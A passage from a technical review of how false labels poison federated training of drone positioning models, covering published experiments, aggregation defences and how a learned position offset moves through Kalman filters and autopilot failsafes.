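Drones normally take many local steps in a round. In the example with one offset, this only speeds up training. After two halving steps, each drone has gone three quarters of the way to its own best value, and $b$ goes through 0, 3 and 3.75 metres towards the same limit of 4. When some drones have much more data on an area than others, extra local steps also change the limit, and can weaken or strengthen the effect of false labels. Suppose the tenth drone has 900 images of a bridge and each of the nine honest drones has 100. Half of the 1,800 labels are false, so with squared error and one step per round the error tends to 20 metres. If each drone instead trains until the offset fits its own labels, the server averages one 40 with nine zeros and gets 4 metres. If the tenth drone has 100 images and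 each of the others has 900, long local training raises the error from 0.5 to 4 metres.

Several theoretical papers describe this shift without reference to wrong labels. *FedSplit* (2020) shows that with two or more local steps, the end point is generally not the pooled optimum unless all participants share an optimum. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) constructs a linear regression in which federated averaging misses the optimum even at a small constant learning rate. In *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, Wang (2026) calculates the smallest possible worst-case shift for a given guarantee on how well-behaved the training is, and finds that this shift grows as the guarantee becomes stronger. In an example in *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025), more local steps bring the end point closer to the average of the participants' own optima if the learning rate is above a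 threshold, and closer to the pooled optimum if it is below.

Drones may also take different numbers of steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that, with small steps and equal weights, each participant's influence is proportional to its number of local steps. If the tenth drone has a faster processor and takes 30 steps while the others take 10, the error tends to 10 metres instead of 4. When every drone goes through all its images in batches of the same size, a drone with three times the images has three times the weight and also takes three times as many steps. By their formula, a tenth drone with 3,000 images would have half of the total influence, and the error would tend to 20 metres instead of 10. Their remedy, FedNova, divides each update by its number of steps before averaging, which restores the intended weights but does not correct the false labels.

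Partial participation makes the result depend on chance. If the server picks five of the ten drones at random each round, the tenth drone takes part in half the rounds, with a weight of one fifth. The shared offset then moves halfway towards 8 metres in the rounds with the tenth drone and halfway towards 0 in the others. Its long-run average is still 4 metres, but the final value can lie anywhere between 0 and 8. The error is at least 4 metres if the tenth drone takes part in the last round, and below 4 otherwise.

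Tolpegin and colleagues observed the same dependence in neural networks trained by 50 participants, five of whom the server picked each round. The model recognised fewer images of the mislabelled class when the last round included at least one participant with wrong labels than when it included none. The average difference was 12 percentage points on photographs of animals and vehicles and 24 on images of clothing. An operator could reduce this element of chance by averaging the shared models from the last several rounds, which would bring the result in the ten-drone example closer to 4 metres.

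The majority argument for classifiers is also weaker for deep networks, because they don't have to give the same answer for all images of a place. A large network can memorise the wrong label of a particular image and carry part of the error over to new images. *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning* (2022) reports experiments with four and fifteen participants, in which the researchers replaced some labels with random other classes. Accuracy on new images fell roughly in a straight line as the share of wrong labels rose, even when that share was below one half. Accuracy also began to decline after 20 rounds, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

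False labels can affect places that the tenth drone never photographed, because a network uses the same parameters for every image. In the classifier above, a training step on an image with features $h$ changes the scores for another image with features $h'$ in proportion to the overlap $h \cdot h'$. If two streets have similar façades, a wrong label in one shifts the model's answer in the other. Correct labels from the second street counteract this. In the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, the mislabelled classes lost between 2 and 10 percentage points, while the eight classes not involved in the relabelling changed by at most 0.34 points in total. But those eight classes had correct labels of their own. Places that resemble a mislabelled street and that no drone has photographed are the most exposed, because the training data contain no correct labels for them.

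## How much damage mislabelled data did in experiments

Experiments on real data sets have found everything from no measurable effect to the loss of an entire class. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things when they report a poisoned share.

### Fifty participants, one relabelled class

Tolpegin and colleagues tested label flipping in 2020, and Perifanis and Pavlidis reused their procedure in October 2026. The 2020 study used photographs of animals and vehicles from the public collection CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, each with ten classes. Each of the 50 participants received a random set of 1,000 photographs or 1,200 pictures of clothing, with about equal numbers from every class. Training ran for 200 rounds, each with five participants who were weighted equally.

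Between one and 25 participants relabelled every image they held of one class as another, for example every dog as a cat. Five such participants would mislabel about 500 of the 5,000 dog images, so only 1 per cent of all training images would be mislabelled. The researchers ran each setting ten times and averaged the results. Their main measure was recall, the share of a class's test images that the model assigns to the right class. The table gives the loss of recall in percentage points for three of the six pairs of classes they tried.

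| Mislabelled participants | Dogs labelled as cats | Trousers labelled as dresses | Shirts labelled as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 (2%) | 0 | 0.1 | gain of 1 |
| 2 of 50 (4%) | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 of 50 (20%) | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 15 of 50 (30%) | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 25 of 50 (50%) | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

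One participant with mislabelled data made almost no difference. When 40 per cent of participants had mislabelled data, the model recognised no dogs, a fall of 69.2 points from its original rate of about 69 per cent. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent, because dogs made up a tenth of the test images. In a test that covered 100 map cells equally, failing completely on one cell would lower overall accuracy by at most one point.

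Results for the eight classes not involved in the relabelling barely changed. When five participants had mislabelled data, recall of the class that received the false labels rose by 0.25 to 3 points.

Relabelling aeroplanes as birds did the most damage at more of the tested shares than relabelling dogs as cats, even though the model trained without false labels mistook 200 test dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds. A drone operator therefore can't rely on a model's ordinary mistakes to predict which map cells false labels would damage most.

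The study's figures for clothing are not fully consistent. Its text describes losses of about 10 points when 4 per cent of participants had mislabelled data and 20 points when 10 per cent did, but its tables list 7.16 and 9.96 points for coats relabelled as shirts. The direction of the effect is clear, but its exact size at these low shares is less certain.

### Early errors, late errors and the last round

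Tolpegin and colleagues also varied when the false labels appeared. If participants with mislabelled data took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall recovered soon after they left, and the finished models were about as good as models trained on correct labels. A few runs on photographs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level.

False labels that appeared only after round 75 made recall swing from one round to the next. When a round had three or four more participants with mislabelled data than the round before, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when their number fell again. The damage from these late labels was also short-lived, but in one run on photographs, the finished model's recall for the affected class was still about 10 points lower than that of a model trained without false labels.

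The last round had the largest effect when coats were relabelled as shirts. Final recall was 89.6 per cent if no participant in that round had false labels and 51.5 per cent if at least one did.

The researchers then made the mislabelled participants more likely to take part in later rounds. When at least 10 per cent of all participants had false labels, losses could exceed 20 points. The same imbalance could arise in a fleet without malice. A drone with the wrong map datum would join more rounds than drones out on missions if it spent most of its time docked, with power and a good link.

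### The objection from large systems

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of the research on poisoning assumes far too many compromised participants. Google's phone keyboard, for example, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to make up 25 per cent of the participants.

They considered systems with thousands to billions of devices, of which the server picks a small fraction each round. Drawing on surveys and discussions with specialists, they estimated that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1 per cent of participants for data poisoning, and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Their reasoning was mostly about cost, since an attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones and keep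 it hidden from security software.

They tested plain averaging with 0.1 per cent of participants mislabelled:

| Data | Participants | Picked per round | Mislabelled | Accuracy without false labels | Accuracy with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 50 | 34 | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 25 | 1 | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Purchase records | 5,000 | 25 | 5 | 85.4% | 85.3% |

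For handwritten characters, the paper's results section gives a loss of about 5 points instead of 2. These losses are still small, given how extreme the participants with mislabelled data were. In the photograph experiment's main tests of averaging, that participant held 50,000 false examples, while an honest one held about 50 examples in total.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this resilience to how the server picks participants. If it picks 25 out of 1,000 each round, any one participant takes part in only 2.5 per cent of rounds and supplies one of the 25 updates in those rounds. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments with five participants holding mislabelled data, about 42 per cent of rounds include at least one of them, and each one picked supplies a fifth of that round's average. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a quantitative study in which averaging could dilute false labels until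 they did little harm.

However, part of the difference comes from how the damage was measured. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, with and without false labels. A sharp drop in the last round would not show up in that figure. They also studied attempts to lower accuracy in general, so they measured it across all classes. By that measure, the experiment in which the model stopped recognising dogs would count as a loss of 3.9 points. Their results support averaging as a way to preserve overall accuracy in very large systems, but don't show that every class is safe.

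### Ten participants with a frozen backbone

The experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis is much closer in size to a drone fleet. They started with MobileNetV4, a small network that others had trained on a large collection of photographs, and trained it further on 40,000 sketches held in one place. It then recognised 97.5 per cent of new sketches.

In the federated stage, the ten participants trained only the network's final layer, which converts a list of image features into a score for each class. This layer has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters. The backbone, the large front part of the network that extracts the features from an image, stayed frozen. False labels could therefore change which class the model associated with a set of features, but not the features themselves.

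The ten participants each held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, with very uneven mixtures of classes. The sketches were chosen to be difficult for the starting model, so that training could still improve it. All ten participants took part in each of the 50 rounds. Those with mislabelled data had every circle labelled as a doughnut, and attack success was the proportion of test circles that the shared model then classified as doughnuts.

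Under averaging, relabelling 2.2 per cent of the training circles left attack success at 0.60 per cent, and relabelling 64.3 per cent raised it to 12.60 per cent. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that agree with an update computed from trusted data. With FLTrust, relabelling 64.3 per cent of the circles raised attack success only to 0.80 per cent, one more test circle than without false labels. Overall accuracy was 96.48 per cent under averaging and 97.64 per cent under FLTrust.

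FLTrust reduced the combined weight of the three mislabelled participants in that run from 34.3 to 19.0 per cent, but did not exclude them. When all ten participants had false labels, attack success reached 97.80 per cent under both rules. FLTrust only delayed the damage, with attack success passing 80 per cent in round nine instead of round seven.

The trusted sketches came from the same source as the test sketches, which favours FLTrust. The starting model's central training also included 403 of the 500 test circles, so averaging may look more resilient here than it would on new images.

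### A small group that failed

Averaging did much worse in *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2021). Five simulated organisations trained a classifier to tell apart four models of the Raspberry Pi, a small computer, by how fast they ran a piece of code. Some organisations had data on only some of the models. With correct labels, the shared classifier was right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

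The researchers then replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the labels at one, two or three organisations with random wrong ones. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when half the labels at any of these organisations were wrong. But when most or all of one organisation's labels were wrong, accuracy dropped to between 20 and 40 per cent if the organisations' model parameters were averaged. Taking the median of each parameter instead kept accuracy at around 90 per cent.

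The sudden failure probably occurred because the correct label was no longer the most common one within an organisation. With half the labels replaced at random, the correct class still has 50 per cent of the labels and each of the three wrong classes has about 17 per cent. With three quarters replaced, each of the four classes has 25 per cent, so the labels carry no information. Each organisation had hundreds of thousands of measurements on average and went through all of them in every round, so it could fit its own labels closely before the server averaged the results.

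Shejwalkar and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion for groups of organisations. In their test with 50 organisations, mislabelled data did no harm under averaging, whether the researchers spread it evenly or concentrated it in a few organisations. But most organisations stayed honest, because the researchers assumed that only a small percentage of the people supplying data to them would send false labels, a much smaller share than one failed organisation in five.

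### Three meanings of "share poisoned"

A figure such as "20 per cent poisoned" can refer to the share of participants with false labels, the share of the affected class that carries them, or the share of the updates in one round that come from mislabelled participants. In the notation used for averaging, with $M$ as the set of mislabelled participants and $N$ as the total number of participants, these are

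$$\frac{|M|}{N}, \qquad \frac{\sum_{k \in M} \tilde n_{k,c}}{\sum_{k} n_{k,c}}, \qquad \frac{|M \cap S_t|}{|S_t|}$$

where $n_{k,c}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ that participant $k$ holds, $\tilde n_{k,c}$ is how many of them it has mislabelled, and $S_t$ is the set of participants in round $t$.

| Experiment | Share of participants | Share of the affected class | Share of a round's updates | Result under averaging |
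|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues, dogs | 20% | about 20% | None in 31% of rounds, 20% or more in the rest | 25.4 points fewer dogs recognised |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, five of ten | 50% | 21.4% | 50% | No change |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, three of ten | 30% | 64.3% | 30% | 12 points more circles taken for doughnuts |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, photographs | 0.1% | False labels in all classes | None in 97.5% of rounds, 4% in the rest | 1.5 points less overall accuracy |

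Tolpegin and colleagues distributed their images at random, so the share of participants with mislabelled data was nearly the same as the share of the affected class that was mislabelled. The two shares can differ widely when data is uneven, as the two runs with sketches show. The share of a round's updates that came from participants with mislabelled data explains why recall fluctuated in the 2020 experiments and why a rare participant with mislabelled data did so little damage in the largest systems.

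These distinctions do not fully explain the differences in damage. About a fifth of the affected class had false labels in both the dog experiment and the sketch experiment with five participants holding mislabelled data, but only the dog experiment showed damage. The dog experiment trained a whole network instead of a final layer, and its participants varied between rounds. Dogs and cats are also harder to tell apart than circles and doughnuts.

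A short calculation shows why that last difference could matter. Suppose a model trained on correct labels would give an image a probability $p$ of showing a dog and $1-p$ of showing a cat. If a share $s$ of all dogs is labelled "cat", the probability of the label "dog" falls to $(1-s)p$. The model then chooses "dog" only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-s)}$$

If 20 per cent of a class's labels name the other class ($s$ = 20 per cent), a model keeps its correct answer only if it would have given the right class a probability $p$ above 0.625 when trained on correct labels. Clear images are still classified correctly, but doubtful ones change class well before false labels form a majority. For example, if a drone's model trained on correct labels gives the right street a probability of only 0.6 against a similar one, its answer changes once more than a sixth of the right street's labels name the other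 street.

The results fit this account only in part. The model's recognition of trousers, which it rarely mistook for dresses, fell little until 30 per cent of participants had mislabelled data. But its recognition of aeroplanes fell heavily, even though it rarely mistook them for birds. The calculation also does not explain why the model recognised no dogs when 40 per cent of the dog images had false labels. None of these experiments changed the type of training while keeping the images, false labels and selection of participants the same.

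### From millions of phones to ten or fifty drones

One faulty drone is 10 per cent of a fleet of ten and 2 per cent of a fleet of fifty. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a share of 0.1 per cent realistic for phones. A fleet would need 1,000 drones for one faulty drone to be that small a share.

Small fleets also lose much of the protection that comes from rarely picking the faulty drone. If every drone in a fleet of fifty takes part in every round, the faulty one supplies 2 per cent of the updates. If the server picks five drones per round, the faulty one supplies 20 per cent of the updates in about one round in ten, and the finished model depends more on which drones took part last.

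Recall hardly changed when one participant in fifty had mislabelled data, which is encouraging. However, those participants all held similar mixtures of images, whereas one drone in fifty could hold every image of a particular map cell. If that drone's data were mislabelled, the errors would come from only 2 per cent of participants but affect 100 per cent of the images in that class.

The cost argument doesn't apply to drones either. It relies on an estimate of how many phones an attacker could take over one by one, but a single spoofing transmitter can mislead every receiver in range without breaking into any of them. A wrong map datum in a shared settings file could also affect the whole fleet at once. In the closest experiment, all ten participants had false labels, and even FLTrust failed.

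Some fleets may have no ground station and exchange models directly. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, using data from 94 vehicles that learned to tell malicious road-safety messages from harmless ones. Average accuracy was 68.1 per cent when each vehicle trained alone and 80.0 per cent when vehicles shared models with their neighbours. Reversing all labels on 25 vehicles cut accuracy with sharing to 73.8 per cent, which was still better than training alone, but reversing them on 47 cut it to 66.2 per cent, which was worse. The researchers reversed the labels on the vehicles that learned best alone, so random faults would probably do less damage.

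In that experiment, the way false labels were spread among the vehicles had little effect on accuracy. Reversing three quarters of the labels on 25 vehicles gave 74.4 per cent accuracy, and reversing a quarter of the labels on 70 vehicles gave 75.4 per cent. If the vehicles had held equal amounts of data, about a fifth of all labels would have been wrong in both cases. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the spread made a large difference, and mislabelling half the data at three organisations did far less harm than mislabelling all of it at one. A fleet whose drones cover separate areas and train for a long time between rounds has more in common with the Raspberry Pi experiment.

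A small fleet has practical advantages. Its operator usually knows every drone and can recall one to inspect its receiver, which nobody could do with a billion phones. The operator can also train a backbone on carefully surveyed images and freeze it before the drones contribute anything.

Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting how much data each participant may contribute. If one drone in a fleet has 3,000 images and the other nine have 1,000 each, a limit of 1,000 would cut that drone's weight from a quarter to a tenth. The limit would not correct the model's answer for a street that only this drone has photographed.

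## How a learned position error changes a drone's flight path

A false position from the shared model affects a drone's flight only through the navigation software, which may combine it with other measurements, use it only as a check, or discard it. The effect on the flight therefore depends on the model's role.

### Where the model sits in the navigation system

The ten drones need their model as the main position source when satellite signals fail. *SatFix* (2026) presents a model suited to this role that estimates a drone's position and heading from one or a few images. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) also describes a method that finds positions from images, without motion sensors or visual odometry. If the flight controller accepts such positions unchecked, an output 40 metres too far east immediately becomes a 40-metre navigation error. A false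 heading takes the drone off course gradually. An uncorrected error of 5 degrees moves it about 9 metres sideways for every 100 metres flown.

The model can instead correct another source that drifts. In *NGPS*, Sharma (2026) used neural networks to match a drone's camera images to satellite images. Once or twice a second, the result corrected the drone's visual-inertial odometry, which estimates movement from camera frames and motion sensors. Across five flights, the root-mean-square error was 10.37 metres with odometry alone, 4.46 metres with image matching alone and 2.94 metres with both. Used this way, a false output moves the position estimate only part of the way towards the wrong place. Sharma's coordinates come from the satellite map, so a misplaced map would affect them, but false receiver labels would not. *Visual Localization via Semantic Structures in Autonomous Photovoltaic Power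 Plant Inspection* (2025) describes the same weakness at solar plants, where a misplaced digital model of the plant shifts the drone's computed positions.

A spoofing detector determines whether a drone relies on its satellite receiver. If the detector misses an attack, the drone keeps using counterfeit positions, and if it raises a false alarm, the drone stops using genuine ones. In *Federated Learning and Lightweight Blockchain for Resilient UAV Communication*, Ajakwe and Kim trained a detector to distinguish genuine signals from three types of counterfeit. Its accuracy was 81.5 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent under federated averaging, but it missed 95 per cent of the most sophisticated attacks.

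A drone could also use the fleet's position model to detect false signals by comparing the model's output with the receiver's. False labels can make this check miss false signals or reject genuine ones. Suppose only the tenth drone photographed an area, while a transmitter was shifting its receiver's reported position 40 metres east, and the model learned the shifted positions. If the transmitter later produces the same shift, the two positions match and the drone raises no alarm. If the transmitter is off, the positions differ by 40 metres and the drone rejects genuine signals.

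A flight policy may not output a position that can be tested, so if false positions distorted its training, the error appears as a wrong turn or a wrong speed. Ajakwe and Kim list biased path planning among the possible results of tampering with a swarm's shared model. Speed limits and obstacle sensors can prevent some accidents, but they do not stop a drone from flying to the wrong street.

### How a Kalman filter treats a false position

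Drones usually estimate their position with a Kalman filter, a procedure that weighs a prediction against each new measurement. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains the steps for an early version of the filter in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. The filter predicts the drone's position from its last estimate and its motion sensors. Small sensor errors add up, so the filter also tracks how uncertain the prediction has become. When a measured position, or fix, arrives, the filter calculates how far it lies from the prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

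$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \hat p + K\,(z - \hat p), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the fix, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of their errors. The gain, $K$, is the fraction of the difference between $z$ and $\hat p$ that the filter corrects. If $\sigma_p$ is 3 metres and $\sigma_m$ is 4 metres, the gain is 9/25, or 0.36.

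The filter can also reject implausible fixes. If the two errors are independent, the difference between prediction and fix has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ metres. PX4, another open-source autopilot, rejects a measurement when the difference exceeds a set number of standard deviations. With a limit of three, the filter in this example rejects any fix more than 15 metres from the prediction.

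Suppose the prediction is correct and the model's fix is 40 metres too far east. The filter rejects it. But the 4-metre error that averaging left in the shared model, when one drone in ten had false labels, is well inside the limit. If every fix has that error, the estimate moves as follows:

| Fix | Difference from the prediction | Correction | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 m | 1.44 m | 1.44 m |
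| 2 | 2.56 m | 0.92 m | 2.36 m |
| 3 | 1.64 m | 0.59 m | 2.95 m |
| 4 | 1.05 m | 0.38 m | 3.33 m |
| 5 | 0.67 m | 0.24 m | 3.57 m |

After $n$ fixes the error is $4(1 - 0.64^n)$ metres, so it is about 3.6 metres after five fixes and approaches 4 metres with more. At Sharma's rate of one or two fixes a second, five fixes take a few seconds. The difference that the filter tests shrinks as the estimate gets worse, so each fix makes the check less likely to catch the error.

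An error in the estimated position shifts the flight path in the opposite direction. *DPM*, by Chen, Dong and Duan, describes how ArduPilot repeatedly compares the estimated position with the planned track and steers the drone back towards the track. If the estimate is 3.6 metres too far east, the drone ends up flying 3.6 metres west of a northbound track, while its log shows it on the track.

The example covers only one direction and assumes no random scatter, no other position source and no steady offset from the motion sensors. The gain stays at 0.36 because the predicted error is 3 metres before every fix. Since each fix reduces that error to 2.4 metres, the motion sensors must add about 1.8 metres of uncertainty before the next one. A drone with good odometry drifts less than that between fixes, so its gain would be lower and the false offset would build up more slowly, but the limit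 would still be 4 metres.

The filter's error figures may also be wrong. Three standard deviations should cover 99.7 per cent of normally distributed errors, but *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) warns that its filter can't be expected to achieve this. Sharma adjusts the assumed measurement error to the quality of each image match, from 1.25 metres for the best matches to 10 metres for the worst. With a predicted error of 3 metres, the gain would range from 0.85 to 0.08. The adjustment improved accuracy in Sharma's flights, but a clear match does not prove that the coordinates are right. If the fleet's model produced a match rated among the best for a place it had learned wrongly, a single fix would move the estimate 3.4 of the 4 metres.

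### When a rejected position comes back

The filter may not reject the 40-metre error for long. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that the filter resets its estimate to the GPS position if a GPS error persists, usually for about seven seconds. PX4's filter may likewise attempt a reset after rejecting a sensor's measurements for long enough. A brief false fix does no harm because it ends before the reset, but a model that is wrong about a whole street will repeat its error for as long as the drone is there, which may be long enough to trigger one.

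Even without a reset, the limit widens because the prediction becomes more uncertain with each rejected fix. In the example, the limit exceeds 40 metres after 48 rejections in a row. ArduPilot also has a failsafe that takes effect when two of its three measures of uncertainty (compass, position and velocity) stay above a threshold for one second. By default, a drone on autopilot then lands where it is, which could be on a road or in a river.

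The effects of intermediate errors are harder to predict. After ten training rounds, the 13-metre error in the area that the tenth drone shared with one honest drone would be within the 15-metre limit. The 16.1-metre error in the area where only the tenth drone had flown is just outside the limit, but ordinary scatter would bring some position fixes within it.

### Why a steady offset is worse than scatter

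If the model's position fixes scatter by 4 metres around the true position, the same filter reduces the scatter to about 1.9 metres, much as training averages out scattered labels. A steady offset of 4 metres eventually shifts the filter's estimate by the full 4 metres. Lowering the filter's gain reduces the scatter further but only delays the full effect of the offset.

*NLOS-Aware TDOA-Based UAV Localization* (2026) shows a similar limit in flight data. Four radio sensors on towers located a drone from its transmissions, but buildings and trees blocked some direct paths and made distances appear too long. The paper proves that a wider signal bandwidth reduces random error but leaves a fixed offset unchanged. In flights at a height of 40 metres, doubling the bandwidth cut the median error from 117 to 59 metres, while doubling it again cut the error only to 52 metres. Each setting had one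 flight, so the figures illustrate the limit more than they test it.

The paper's error model also treats the offset as nearly constant while the drone hovers and as fluctuating while it moves. Position errors from images could behave similarly, because a hovering drone photographs the same ground repeatedly, so an error that varies from street to street stays nearly constant at that spot. The filter treats these repeated fixes as independent evidence and therefore underestimates the uncertainty in the drone's position.

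Ordinary label errors may be closer to random scatter than to a consistent shift. *ContinuLoc* (2026) corrected the recorded GPS positions in a drone data set, and the corrections centred near zero but covered a wide range. A model trained on data with such errors could still have local offsets, but it would be less likely to shift position estimates across the whole district in one direction.

### Errors that the whole fleet shares

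Copies of the same model produce the same position estimate from the same image. If two of the drones photograph a bridge under similar conditions, both will estimate their positions as 4 metres too far east, and comparing the estimates will not reveal the error. Averaging the ten drones' estimates would make the result look more reliable without reducing the offset.

Measuring the distance between two drones by radio may not help either. If both reported positions are 4 metres too far east, the distance between them will still match the radio measurement. The comparison becomes useful when the model's error differs between places. If one drone is in an area where the offset is 4 metres east and another, further east, is where it is 40 metres, their reported separation will be 36 metres too long.

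Redundancy works better when the sources can fail separately. PX4 can run several filters side by side, each with a different combination of motion sensors and compasses, and select the most consistent one. A fault in one sensor then affects only some of the filters. But if all the filters receive positions from the same model, its offset affects them all. A drone that still has a version of the model from before the false labels entered training could provide a more useful comparison than nine drones with the current version.

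### Comparison with spoofing in flight

Spoofing a drone in flight can produce the same false position as a mislabelled model, but the two problems spread and end differently.

| | Spoofing in flight | Error learned from false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Drones at risk | Those in range whose receivers accept the signal | All that use the model in the affected area |
| Duration | Until the receiver recovers | As long as that version of the model is in use |
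| What ends it | Switching off the transmitter, leaving its range or ignoring the receiver | Installing a corrected model or using another position source |

A spoofing attacker can change the false position during the flight and, as Yu and colleagues note, may be able to steal the drone. Nobody can control a learned error this way, because the model gives the same position for a given image until its next update. But a learned error needs no transmitter and can affect drones that have never been near one. It may also go unnoticed for months if the fleet uses the model only when satellite signals fail, because the drones then have the least to check the model's position against.

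A drone with a learned position error may keep that error even after genuine satellite signals return. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* describes an experimental setting in which the drone stops using satellite positions when they become unreliable and continues on other sources. PX4 also has an input for global positions from systems such as visual navigation. When the satellite signals return, PX4 uses them again only if they are close enough to its current estimate. A drone that is 4 metres off would probably accept them, perhaps with a jerk as it corrects its course, but one that is 40 metres off might reject them as faulty and continue on the false position.

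PX4's default mode is quicker to return to satellite positions. If the drone is using no other position source, it resets its position to the satellite measurement, even if that measurement is spoofed. The operator faces a trade-off, because settings that protect a drone from spoofing also make it rely more on its model.

### When a few metres matter

An error of 4 metres is not unusual for image-based positioning. The baseline system in *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (2025) placed 74.1 per cent of test images within 5 metres of the correct position and 94.2 per cent within 20 metres. On a survey over open fields, a 4-metre shift may move the edge of the map only slightly.

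Landing leaves less room for error. A drone that is 4 metres off will miss a pad 2 metres across unless it can steer by something on the pad during the final descent. The drone in the solar-plant study similarly measures its position relative to the panels it can see, so it can keep the right distance from them even if the plant's coordinates are wrong.

In a narrow corridor, a steady offset leaves less room for ordinary errors. Suppose a drone follows the middle of a 20-metre-wide street, and its position error has a standard deviation of 2.4 metres. Ignoring the drone's own width, it has 10 metres on either side. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that one carries the drone past the edge of the street is about 3 in 100,000 at any given moment. With a 4-metre offset, only 6 metres remain on one side, and the chance rises to about 6 in 1,000, roughly 200 times as high.

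The risk of a collision between aircraft depends on which position source each one uses. If two of the fleet's drones fly parallel routes 10 metres apart and the model shifts both by 4 metres in the same direction, they stay 10 metres apart. If one of them still has good satellite reception and navigates by that instead, the gap could shrink to 6 metres. The gap to a helicopter or another operator's drone could shrink in the same way, because neither would share the fleet's error. The risk could therefore be highest at the edge of a jammed area, where only some aircraft have lost their satellite signals.

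## Experiments on positioning, driving and drone navigation

Experiments on photographs, sketches and small computers measure how often a model picks the wrong class. Navigation errors also have a size in metres, but only a few studies of corrupted federated training measure anything comparable.

### Phones in five buildings

Singampalli, Gufran and Pasricha (2024), in *SAFELOC*, trained a shared model to locate a phone inside a building from its Wi-Fi reception. The input is a fingerprint, a list of signal strengths from the access points in range. The buildings had between 78 and 203 access points. The model matches the fingerprint to one of 48 to 90 reference points, spaced a metre apart along a path. It is a classifier, like a drone model that matches an image to a map cell, but the researchers measured its errors in metres.

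The experiments used fingerprints collected in five buildings with six models of phone. Central training used five fingerprints per reference point from one phone, and the tests used one fingerprint per point from each of the other five phones. One of those five, an HTC phone, also supplied the corrupted training data.

During the federated stage, a phone has no record of its true position, so it estimates its position with the current model and then trains on that estimate as the label. If the shared model already gives wrong positions in a corridor, honest phones will therefore produce wrong labels for it in the next round. The ten drones avoid this loop because they take their labels from satellite receivers. They would enter it if they labelled images with the model's estimates whenever they lost the satellite signal.

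Singampalli and colleagues tested five kinds of corruption. Four alter the fingerprints to mislead the model. The fifth, label flipping, keeps the genuine fingerprint but randomly changes the location. They first tried label flipping and one kind of altered fingerprint on two existing systems, FedLoc and FedHIL. FedLoc uses federated averaging. FedHIL, an earlier system from the same group, combines only selected parts of the phones' models to cope with differences between phones.

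| System | Rise in mean error with false locations | Rise in mean error with altered fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| FedLoc | 3.5-fold | 6.5-fold |
| FedHIL | 3.9-fold | 3.25-fold |

FedHIL's way of combining models halved the damage from altered fingerprints but did slightly worse than plain averaging against false location labels. An operator worried about false labels therefore can't rely on tests that corrupt only the inputs.

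SAFELOC has two defences. One runs on the phone, where an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) checks each fingerprint. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, the phone treats the fingerprint as altered and uses a cleaned version. This check can't catch a false label, because the fingerprint that goes with it is genuine.

The defence against false labels runs on the server. It compares each parameter that a phone returns, $w_i^k$, with the same parameter in the shared model, $w_i$, and calculates a factor

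$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + |w_i^k - w_i|}$$

The server multiplies the phone's parameter by $s_i$ before combining it with the shared model. If the shared value is 0.5 and the phone returns 0.6, $s_i$ is 0.91. If the phone returns 1.5, $s_i$ falls to 0.5.

SAFELOC's published formulas do not fully explain its protection. The last one adds the scaled parameters to the shared ones, so a phone that had changed nothing would double every parameter. The working software must average or rescale somewhere. With the phones' optimiser and learning rate, a parameter also typically moves by no more than about 0.01 in 100 steps, which gives a scaling factor of 0.99 and hardly restrains a false update. Some of SAFELOC's resilience may come from these small training steps.

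Singampalli and colleagues varied the strength of corruption from 1 to 100 per cent. They define strength for altered fingerprints but not for labels, where it presumably means the share of labels changed. SAFELOC's mean error was stable at strengths below 10 per cent. With false labels, the error began to rise at 20 per cent and reached 4.38 metres at 100 per cent. For comparison, on a straight path with 60 reference points, a randomly chosen wrong point is about 20 metres from the right one on average.

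The paper's headline result, that other systems' mean errors were up to 5.9 times as large as SAFELOC's, applies to altered fingerprints. With false labels, the mean errors of the five systems compared with SAFELOC, including FedLoc and FedHIL, were 1.2 to 2.11 times as large as its own. FEDCC, which groups similar updates, and FEDLS, which looks for anomalous ones, also coped well with false labels.

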